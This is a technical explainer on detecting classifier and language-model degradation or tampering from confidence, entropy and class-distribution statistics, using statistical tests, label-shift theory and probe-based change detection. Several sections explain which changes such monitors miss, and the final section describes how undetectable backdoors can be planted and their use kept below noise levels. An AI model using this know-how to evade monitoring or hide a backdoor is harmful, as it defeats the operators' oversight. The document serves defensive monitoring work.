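# Monitoring model confidence, entropy and class distribution to detect degradation or tampering

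## The output statistics and what can move them

A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or one of several diagnoses for a chest scan. A language model does much the same at each step of writing, where the classes are tokens (words and fragments of words). Both compute a probability for every option and use those probabilities to select an answer.

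Operators want to know when a classifier has degraded or been tampered with. Measuring its accuracy requires correct labels, which often arrive late or never. A hospital, for example, may wait months to learn whether a predicted illness developed. The model's output probabilities are available immediately. Output monitoring means tracking simple statistics of these probabilities and comparing recent values with a reference window, an earlier period or sample that the operator trusts. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, names entropy, confidence and the frequency of each predicted class as statistics to monitor when labels are unavailable. Many things can change these statistics, and some of them are harmless.

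### From scores to statistics

The last layer of the model produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The largest of these is the maximum probability, which most people call the model's confidence. Entropy measures how far the probability spreads over the options:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

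Entropy is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all k classes are equally probable. Its highest value is ln k, which is 1.10 nats for three classes. If the model assigned nᵢ of the last N inputs to class i, that class's share is nᵢ/N. The class distribution is a cruder measure because it exists only for a batch of inputs, while each input has its own maximum probability and entropy.

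For a classifier with three classes and logits (2, 1, 0), softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. Multiplying every logit by 1.5 raises the top probability to 0.786 and lowers the entropy to 0.62 nats, but the predicted class stays the same. Doing this on every input would raise average confidence without changing accuracy or the class distribution. Adding 10 to every logit does not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

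Maximum probability and entropy usually change together, but entropy can change while the maximum stays the same. For example, the distributions (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats.

### The same quantities in a language model

For a language model, the counterparts of a classifier's confidence and entropy are the logprob of the chosen token, which is the logarithm of its probability, and the entropy of the next-token distribution. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean lower probability. The counterpart of the class distribution is a count of first tokens over many requests, or of answer choices if the prompt restricts the reply to a few options.

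*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, uses a prompt that restricts the model to labeling a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. For the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot", the illustrative output gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. An operator could log the top label's probability as confidence and count each label over a day of traffic.

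Services usually draw the next token at random after dividing all logits by a number called the temperature. Multiplying the logits by 1.5 therefore has the same effect as setting the temperature to two thirds. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines logprobs at temperature 1, regardless of the sampling temperature. When logprobs are reported that way, changing the temperature setting affects how often each answer appears but not the logprobs.

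An outside observer usually can't compute exact entropy, because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, and services return only the top few. Dong gives a limit of 1 to 20 alternatives for Gemini. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to the models of more than 60 providers, return logprobs, and that these return between 5 and 20. Some of the newest models return none. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the logprob parameters unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so outside observers of those two models have only the text to work from.

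To see what the cut-off costs, write ε for the probability that the listed tokens leave over. The exact entropy is then

H = (the −p ln p terms of the listed tokens) − ε ln ε + ε × H(tail)

where H(tail) is the entropy among the unlisted tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The observer can work out ε by subtraction. H(tail) stays unknown, and can lie anywhere from 0, if one token holds all the leftover probability, to ln M, if M unlisted tokens share it equally. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) treats the whole tail as one extra token, which amounts to dropping the last term, so the result is a lower bound. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) uses the equal-shares case to get an upper bound on what is missing.

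In Dong's output, the three listed labels leave about 1% of the probability unaccounted for. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the entropy could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.24 nats, depending on how that 1% is distributed.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) measured how much probability 12 language models put on their top tokens. The top token alone held 57–65%, the top five 88–98% and the top 20 between 95% and 99.7%. With the same vocabulary of 150,000, a 5% remainder leaves up to 0.6 nats of entropy unaccounted for, a figure *AdaKP* (2026) also gives, while a 0.3% remainder leaves at most 0.04. With only the top five tokens and 12% of the probability missing, the gap could reach 1.4 nats.

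These are worst cases, and the approximation looks better in practice. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between top-20 entropy and the exact value. That is good evidence that the approximation ranks tokens well, but weaker evidence that it suits monitoring, which may need to detect a shift of a few hundredths of a nat in an average. The remainder also tends to grow when the distribution flattens, so an estimate that drops the tail will tend to understate a rise in entropy. Rescaling the listed tokens' probabilities to sum to one does not reliably fix this, because the rescaled estimate can be too high or too low, as *AdaKP* notes. An operator should at least use the same number of tokens and the same formula in the reference window and afterwards.

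### Calibration, and where the warning signal came from

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of predictions made at 0.8 should be correct. In the logit example, both versions of the classifier give identical answers, one at a confidence of 0.665 and the other at 0.786, so their accuracy is the same but at most one of them can be calibrated. Calibration can also worsen without any change to the model. Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, which may underpredict risk in a hospital where 20% do.

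Confidence can be useful for monitoring even when it is poorly calibrated. The standard reference is *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed the maximum softmax probability as a warning signal for both wrong answers and inputs unlike the training data. A classifier of handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average confidence of 91%, even though noise contains no digits. Real digits scored higher still, so the maximum probability separated them from noise with an AUC of 0.90. (The AUC is the chance that a detector correctly ranks a random pair, one from each group; guessing gives 0.5.) The signal was weaker when the change was subtle, with an AUC of only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and run on weblogs.

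Better detectors soon followed. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the original detector as a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". These methods all judge one input at a time. A monitor pools thousands of inputs, so it can detect shifts too small to show in any one of them, but its operators then have to work out what caused the shift.

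### Five causes of a shift

The table lists the possible explanations. X is the input, Y is the right answer, and P(Y given X) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. The medical examples in the first three rows come from Guan and colleagues.

| Cause | What changes | Example | Can it move live outputs? | Can it move fixed probes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | P(X); P(Y given X) stays the same | A model trained on elderly patients meets younger ones | Yes | No |
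| Label shift | P(Y); each class looks as it did before | An outbreak makes a disease more common | Yes | No |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | New guidelines change the diagnosis for the same findings | Not by itself | No |
| Parameter change | The model's weights | Fine-tuning, compression, a memory fault, a planted backdoor | Yes | Yes |
| Serving change | Software, hardware, routing, sampling or system prompt | A provider moves the model to different GPUs | Yes | Yes |

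Many papers, including one by Guan and colleagues, call input shift "covariate shift". Label shift tends to change the distribution of predicted classes, since a model will usually predict sickness more often when more of the patients are sick. Black box shift detection builds on this effect.

Concept drift doesn't change a model's output probabilities if only the correct answers change, because the output depends on the input and the weights. *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, from the documentation for the DataEval software tool, still recommends monitoring entropy to detect concept drift. This can work only when the inputs also change, as they often do in practice. The documentation also warns that the method may miss drift when a model remains confident but wrong.

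The last two rows cover a wide range of events. Chauvin and colleagues list fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights), quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits), backdoors, edited system prompts, new GPU software and different sets of GPUs. They don't try to tell these apart, reasoning that any systematic difference can matter to someone relying on the service. The distinction matters a great deal for detecting tampering, but the output statistics alone are rarely enough to make it.

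### Live traffic and fixed probes

One of the two ways to collect the outputs is to monitor live traffic, recording the statistics for whatever real users send. This needs no extra requests and covers the inputs that matter, but the mix of inputs keeps changing. A tax deadline or a viral post can shift average entropy even when the model hasn't changed.

Fixed probes remove that source of movement. The observer sends the same input each time, so a systematic change in the output must come from the model or its serving system. Chauvin and colleagues use the single letter "x" as their prompt and request one token back, which costs about $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. However, probes cannot detect that users have started asking about something new, and a parameter change that acts only on certain inputs may not affect the output on the chosen probes.

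Monitoring both live traffic and probes helps to identify the cause of a change. If live entropy rises while the probe results stay steady, the operator should check the inputs first. If both change, the operator should check the weights and the servers. Outside customers can also send probes, but only the operator and, to a lesser extent, large customers can monitor live traffic.

### Identical requests, different outputs

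On most language model services, the same request does not always produce the same numbers, which complicates the use of probes. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation between identical requests to batching, although many people blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. One customer's logits therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

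The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the mechanism. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in a logit changes which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. With software that kept the order of additions constant, all 1,000 answers matched, but that software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a run that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the order kept constant.

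*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probabilities varied between runs of the same model. It tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, running each configuration 50 times with other prompts in the batch. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably. The logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range. The probabilities behaved differently because, under softmax, a small change in a logit changes its probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. A logit change of 0.1 therefore shifts a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.001.

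Logprobs are more sensitive than probabilities to small changes in the logits. A small change in a token's logit changes its logprob by about (1 − p) times as much, which is nearly the full amount for an unlikely token. If a monitor records the logprobs of low-ranked alternatives, those values should fluctuate even when the corresponding probabilities appear constant.

Nondeterminism averages out, unlike a serving change. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around a stable mean. A lasting change of hardware or configuration can move that mean. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could produce significantly different responses with the model unchanged. The observer therefore has to compare samples of responses,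 because a difference between two single responses proves very little.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares two sets of observations and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) applies two classical tests to a classifier's outputs.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits continuous quantities such as confidence or entropy. For each sample, let F(z) be the share of observations at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

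D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

Suppose five reference inputs had maximum probabilities of 0.62, 0.80, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.95, and five recent ones had 0.55, 0.60, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.90. At z = 0.78, four of the five recent values are at or below z but only one of the reference values is, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the largest at any z. Even a gap this large has a p-value of 0.36 with so few samples. With 100 observations on each side, the same gap would almost never arise by chance.

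For the class distribution the chi-squared test is the usual choice. It compares each observed count O with the count E that would be expected if both periods had the same class shares:

X² = sum over all cells of (O − E)² / E

Suppose the model assigned 200 reference inputs to three classes as 120, 60 and 20, and 200 recent inputs as 100, 60 and 40. Pooling the two periods gives expected counts of 110, 60 and 30 for each. In each period, the first class adds 100/110 to the chi-squared statistic, the second adds nothing and the third adds 100/30. The total is 8.48, most of it from the rarest class. This exceeds the 5% threshold for three classes, which is 5.99, and gives a p-value of 0.014.

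Rabanser and colleagues also apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each class's probability separately. More tests mean more chances of a false positive, so they require the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05 divided by the number of classes, the Bonferroni correction. DataEval runs a single test on entropy and advises against using training data as the reference, because models are typically more confident on inputs they trained on. For fixed probes, Chauvin and colleagues average each token's logprob over repeated requests and measure how much the averages differ between an earlier and a later group of requests. They then shuffle the requests between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

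A small p-value means that a difference would rarely arise by chance, not that it is harmful. With 10,000 observations on each side, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of 0.02 is significant at the 5% level, and an ordinary change in a busy service's users will produce gaps of that size. The tests also assume independent observations, and a burst of near-identical requests from one customer violates that assumption. An operator who runs a test every hour at the 5% level should expect more than one false alarm a day from an unchanged model, so alarm rules that test repeatedly need stricter thresholds than a single comparison.

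## Theory: what a change in outputs can and cannot show

A two-sample test can show that a model's outputs have changed. To learn why, an observer has to assume that something else stayed the same, and the main theoretical results differ in which assumption they make.

### A fixed model and a changing mix of classes

The easiest case is label shift, a change in the class frequencies alone, with the model held fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that an operator can then detect the change from the predicted classes alone, a method they named black box shift detection. Write p for the reference period and q for the recent one. They assume that:

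- inputs within each true class have the same distribution in both periods, so p(x given y) = q(x given y);
- every class that occurs in the recent period also occurred in the reference period;
- the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. Entry (i, j) of this matrix is the share of class-j inputs that the classifier assigns to class i.

The proof is short. A prediction depends on the true class only through the input. If pneumonia scans look the same in January as they did in August, a fixed classifier flags the same share of them in both months. The overall share of inputs assigned to class i is therefore

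q(predicted i) = Σⱼ p(predicted i given true j) × q(true j)

or, for all classes at once, predicted shares = C × true shares, where C is the confusion matrix. If C has an inverse, only one set of true shares can produce a given set of predicted shares. So the predicted frequencies change if and only if the true frequencies do. The operator can measure C on old labeled data, which means that no new labels are necessary, and multiplying the predicted shares by C⁻¹ gives an estimate of the new true shares.

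A classifier can meet the invertibility condition even if it is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. The condition fails when the classifier cannot distinguish between two classes. If it predicts "cold" and "flu" at the same rates for patients with either illness, the proportion of patients with each illness could change without affecting how often it makes each prediction.

A classifier that only just meets the condition gives poor estimates. With two classes, the inversion comes to

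true share = (predicted share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

where recall is the share of true positives that the classifier flags. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the denominator is 0.85, and an error of one percentage point in the predicted share becomes an error of 1.2 points in the estimate. With a recall of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, the same error becomes ten points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version, in which the bound on the squared error grows as the inverse square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

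After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator since 1966. The confusion-matrix method is still in use, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes it as one of two state-of-the-art approaches, along with maximum likelihood.

### Several explanations for one rise

Lipton and colleagues' motivating example is a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier in August. The classifier flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January. They reason that the inputs must have changed, because the classifier has not. An operator worried about tampering can't assume that the classifier is unchanged.

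Suppose a classifier has the 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate used above, and 10% of patients have pneumonia. It flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of patients. One week the flagged share rises to 22%. An intact classifier should produce this rise if pneumonia has doubled to 20% of patients, since 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%. But a damaged classifier would flag the same share if pneumonia stayed at 10% and the false-positive rate rose to 14.4%, since 0.9 × 10% + 0.144 × 90% is also about 22%.

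Input shift is another possible explanation. Local clinics might start forwarding more suspicious-looking scans, while any given scan remains as likely as before to show pneumonia. For simplicity, we assume that the mix of scans stays the same within both the flagged and unflagged groups.

| What happened | Flagged | Patients with pneumonia | Flagged patients who have it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
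| Reference period | 13.5% | 10% | 67% | 94.5% |
| Pneumonia doubles | 22% | 20% | 82% | 94.0% |
| Clinics forward more suspicious scans | 22% | 15.6% | 67% | 91.8% |
| Classifier damaged | 22% | 10% | 41% | 86.0% |

Black box shift estimation returns 20% for each of the last three rows because it applies the old confusion matrix to the same flagged share, but this is correct for only one row. In the damaged case, the estimate would falsely indicate an outbreak, and data from more patients would make it more precise without correcting the error.

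Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that unlabeled inputs determine a classifier's accuracy only if some assumption about the shift fixes P(Y given X), the link between inputs and right answers. Assuming either input shift or label shift fixes it, but the two assumptions can give different accuracies for the same inputs. So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabeled inputs works for every kind of shift, and Garg and colleagues say that this includes their own. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem, that more unlabeled data describes the inputs more exactly but can't show which of the compatible label patterns produced them.

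A nearly correct assumption can still lead to wrong results. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) reports a simulation with five classes and prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The sets did so under label shift, but when the variance of the inputs within each class was 20% larger, coverage fell below 90% at every sample size for the standard estimate, and even for a version that used the true class frequencies.

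The operator can often identify a damaged classifier by running it again on stored scans from the reference period. An intact classifier flags 13.5% of them, as before, while the damaged one flags about 22% if the damage affects those scans in the same way. The operator needs labels to choose between the other two explanations. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, it takes about 90 labeled patients from the flagged group to tell whether 82% or 67% of them were flagged correctly. It takes about 15 to tell 82% from the damaged classifier's 41%.

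*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) offers a test for labels that arrive one at a time, as they usually do. The operator states the supposed label shift and checks it against each new outcome, without fixing the number of outcomes in advance. The test can confirm that the outcomes support the stated shift, but it doesn't estimate its size.

### From weights to entropy

If the input stays fixed and the weights change slightly, each logit changes by roughly the sum of the weight changes, each multiplied by that logit's sensitivity to that weight. These sensitivities form the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per logit and one column per weight. We call the logit changes δ₁ to δₖ.

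Under softmax, raising logit zᵢ raises its own probability at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Each probability contributes −(ln pⱼ + 1) times its own change to the entropy, and collecting the terms gives

dH/dzᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + 1) + pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ(ln pⱼ + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to one and Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ is −H. The ones cancel, leaving

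dH/dzᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) uses this formula to explain how entropy changes during reinforcement learning. Raising an option's logit concentrates the distribution and lowers entropy when the option's probability pᵢ is above e^(−H). When pᵢ is below that level, raising the logit spreads the distribution out and increases entropy.

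In the earlier example with logits (2, 1, 0), the dividing level is 0.435, and only the top option's probability, 0.665, is above it. The three derivatives are −0.283, 0.141 and 0.142. They sum to zero because raising all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising the top logit by 0.1 should therefore lower entropy by about 0.028, and the actual decrease is 0.029.

A change in the weights moves all the logits at once, so the effects add up:

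ΔH ≈ −Σᵢ pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H) δᵢ

To first order, the change in entropy is minus the covariance between the log probabilities and the logit changes, with each option weighted by its probability. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives this formula. Entropy falls when a weight change favors already probable options and rises when it favors improbable ones.

Some weight changes barely affect entropy. In the same example, raising the second logit by 0.1 and lowering the third by 0.1 changes entropy by less than 0.001 nats, even though the second class's probability rises by two percentage points. A monitor that logs only entropy would miss this change, but logging each class's probability could reveal it.

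The direction of an entropy change is also weak evidence of whether the model got better or worse. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with two billion parameters in runs that differed only in how they treated responses that hit the length limit. Leaving those responses out of the training signal lowered entropy, and counting them as failures raised it. Both effects came from a mismatch between how the system sampled text and how it computed updates, and they disappeared when the researchers removed the mismatch.

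### Why a confident output hides small changes

For the maximum probability, label the leading option 1. As long as it stays in the lead,

Δp₁ ≈ p₁(δ₁ − Σⱼ pⱼδⱼ)

With two options, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits. If the gap changes by d, the maximum probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d, and entropy changes in the opposite direction by about p(1 − p)d times the gap. The table gives both changes for a change of 0.1 in the gap.

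| Maximum probability | Logit gap | Change in maximum probability | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

The same logit change has about 2,500 times less effect on the maximum probability when that probability is 0.9999 than when it is 0.5. The weights of a classifier that is nearly certain about most of its inputs could therefore change while its average confidence and average entropy hardly move. The change may still matter, because the same weights also affect its outputs in uncertain cases. Logprobs of the low-ranked options would still show the change, but many monitors don't record them.

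Entropy is also insensitive to small changes near a tie. With two options, it reaches its maximum when they are equally likely, so a small change there has almost no first-order effect on it. It is most sensitive when the larger probability is about 0.82. A monitor that tracks near-ties should therefore record which option wins or each option's probability.

### Signal and noise when only the text is visible

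Many language model services show customers only text, not probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on tracking logprobs, analyzes how well such a customer can detect a small weight change. The customer sends the same prompt n times and records the first token of each reply. The weights change by a small amount ε in a direction h, which lists the relative change to each weight and has length one.

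Two quantities matter. The signal is how far the token probabilities move, which is ε times Jh, where J is the Jacobian of the probabilities. The noise comes from random sampling, and for one token its covariance matrix is F. Combining them gives

SNR² = (Jh)ᵀ F⁻¹ (Jh)

For a false-alarm rate of α, the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve is approximately

Φ(Q − √n × ε × SNR)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Q is its upper α point, 1.645 when α is 5%. The result describes small changes and large samples, and it treats the requests as independent. In that setting a single number, the SNR, decides how hard the problem is.

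Chauvin and colleagues then use the structure of the softmax to simplify it. If τ is the temperature and Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance of the sampled token across the whole vocabulary, then

SNR² = (1/τ²) × hᵀ J_zᵀ Σ J_z h

where J_z is the Jacobian of the logits. The product J_z h is just the list of logit changes per unit of weight change. Multiplying it out shows that SNR² is the variance of those logit changes, weighting each token by its probability, divided by the squared temperature.

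The Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights determines how much the logits respond to a given weight change. If a prompt's logits hardly depend on the altered weights, the customer can learn almost nothing about the change from that prompt, however many times they send it. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance of the logit changes is zero and the customer can't detect the change from the text.

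The covariance has two opposing effects on detection. A spread-out distribution has more sampling noise, which makes detection harder, but its probabilities also respond more strongly to changes in the logits. The formula squares the response but not the noise, so the net effect is to make detection easier. With two tokens, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared change in the gap between their logits, so changes are again harder to detect when the model is confident.

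A customer who already knows the original distribution and wants error rates of 5% in both directions needs about

n = 10.8 × τ² / (p(1 − p) × d²)

replies to detect a change of d in the gap. At temperature 1 and d = 0.1, that is about 4,300 replies for two tied tokens, 109,000 when the top token has a probability of 0.99, and almost 11 million at 0.9999. So choosing the right prompt can matter far more than sending more requests.

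### Tied tokens near temperature zero

Lowering the temperature divides by a smaller τ², which increases the SNR, but it also concentrates the distribution on the top token, which shrinks Σ and reduces the SNR. Chauvin and colleagues prove that whether the top tokens tie determines which effect dominates.

Suppose the top token's logit exceeds the next highest by g. At temperature τ, every other token's probability is at most exp(−g/τ) times the top token's. As τ approaches zero, this bound shrinks much faster than 1/τ² grows, so the SNR goes to zero. The model then gives the same answer every time, and a small weight change doesn't alter it.

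If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, their probabilities stay equal at every temperature. As τ approaches zero, the covariance settles at a fixed, nonzero value while 1/τ² grows without limit, so the SNR goes to infinity. The only exceptions are weight changes that move all the tied logits by exactly the same amount, and a random change has probability zero of doing so. Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such ties border inputs.

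With two tokens, the squared SNR per unit change in the gap behaves as follows.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Logit gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.000000000000000002 |

At temperature 1, the two prompts are almost equally good for detecting a change in the gap. At 0.1, the prompt with an exact tie needs only about 43 replies to reveal the change that took 4,300 at temperature 1. At 0.01, the same change turns an even split into near certainty for one token, so a handful of replies is enough. By that temperature, the prompt with a gap of 0.5 is useless for detecting the change.

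Logits are real numbers, so an exact tie has probability zero in theory, but Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts that behave as if they had one. They attribute this to rounding and to the nondeterminism of model servers. To find these prompts, the customer sends each candidate three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. Three tries detect an even two-way tie 75% of the time. Three is the most efficient number of tries unless more than three quarters of the candidates are border inputs.

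The simplest alarm rule checks whether a token appears in one period but not in the other. If an unchanged model is evenly split between two tokens, three new replies to one prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time, which would trigger a false alarm. With ten replies, this falls to 0.2%. Averaging over several prompts also helps, and in controlled tests the method came close to the accuracy of one that reads logprobs.

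The theorem describes the limit as temperature approaches zero, and real services don't always follow it. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many behave differently at a setting of exactly zero than at very low temperatures, possibly because the software treats zero as a special case. At zero, rounding noise alone can decide a tie, so a change in server load might alter how often the tie breaks each way even if the weights stay the same. Extreme sensitivity helps detect changes, but harmless serving changes can set off the same alarm as tampering.

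### A swap that leaves every average unchanged

Statistics that pool many inputs can also miss very large changes. Suppose a classifier sorts equal numbers of cat, dog and horse photographs. It is right 90% of the time and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong classes. Someone then rotates its output labels, so that it reports every predicted cat as a dog, every dog as a horse and every horse as a cat.

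Each photograph has the same probabilities as before, but they are attached to different class names. Maximum probability and entropy do not depend on the names, so neither changes for any photograph. The class distribution stays at one third each. Accuracy falls from 90% to 5%, because the only correct answers left are former errors that the rotation happens to fix.

Black box shift detection finds nothing here. The operator would correctly conclude that the true class frequencies have not changed, but would not learn of the damage. Testing each class's probability separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do, would help only if the three classes already had different patterns of confidence. The rotation is easier to detect when the classes are unbalanced. If the original shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, the rotation would change them to 10%, 60% and 30%, and a chi-squared test would detect this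 from a few dozen photographs.

An operator can detect the rotation by comparing predictions on individual inputs. If the operator stores the predicted label for each of a set of fixed probes and runs them again after the rotation, every label will have changed, so a single probe is enough. This requires the old predictions but not the correct answers. The operator must store a record for each probe, because a summary of the probe results would miss the rotation just as a summary of live traffic does.

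A real fault is unlikely to be this neat, though an error in a label file could cause one that is. It is easier to imagine a smaller version, in which an attacker makes a classifier mistake some cats for dogs and an equal number of dogs for cats, so that the class counts stay the same.

### Concept drift with unchanged inputs

When only the correct answers change (pure concept drift), a fixed model's outputs stay exactly the same, even on individual probes, however far accuracy falls. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) shows that the distribution of any statistic computed from the inputs, including any output of a fixed model, cannot change unless the input distribution changes. In its simulations of pure concept drift, every metric changed by exactly zero in both of the domains it covers.

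*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which concerns models that rank stocks, makes the same point in terms of error rates. For any test, the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate is at least one minus the total variation distance between the two output distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event). When the distributions are identical, the distance is zero, so the two error rates add up to at least one and no test has a lower total than a coin toss.

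No refinement of the output statistics solves this problem, so the operator needs at least some new labels. Even with labels, detection isn't guaranteed. According to *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, earlier theoretical work found that no detector based only on a model's losses catches every kind of concept drift.

When both the inputs and their correct answers change, the size of the shift in a model's outputs reflects how much the inputs changed. The outputs can shift a lot when accuracy has barely dropped, or only slightly when the correct answer has changed for a rare but important group of cases.

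### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor makes a model behave normally except on inputs that contain a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They considered a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly alter any input to get the output it wants.

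"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two versions of the result that a model's trainer can hide a backdoor from the client who receives it. In the black-box version, the client can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, a backdoor can be added to any classifier so that no efficient procedure will find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. In the white-box version, the client has the full weights and the training data and still can't efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one. This stronger guarantee covers only certain simple kinds of model and relies on the assumed difficulty of particular mathematical problems. It has not been shown for large language models trained in the usual way.

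Fixed probes don't help an observer without the key detect such a backdoor, because finding a probe that reveals it is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Ordinary traffic doesn't help either, since triggers almost never occur in it by chance. Once the attacker uses the backdoor, the altered outputs appear in live traffic, but a careful attacker can keep them rare. If the pneumonia classifier sees 10,000 patients and the attacker changes ten results, the flagged share moves by 0.1 percentage points, while random variation between batches of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points.

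Later work has looked for defenses that avoid the impossible step. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked whether a defender who can inspect the model can tell if a particular input is a trigger. They require the attack to work for a randomly chosen trigger, because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily. Defense is then possible for kinds of model simple enough to learn efficiently from examples but, again under cryptographic assumptions, not for very rich ones.

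*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. The method queries the model on several random but related inputs and combines the answers, so that a fault on one chosen input has little influence. It works when the true labels follow a sufficiently regular pattern, such as one close to a linear function. It is an open question whether it can extend to the tasks people use large models for.

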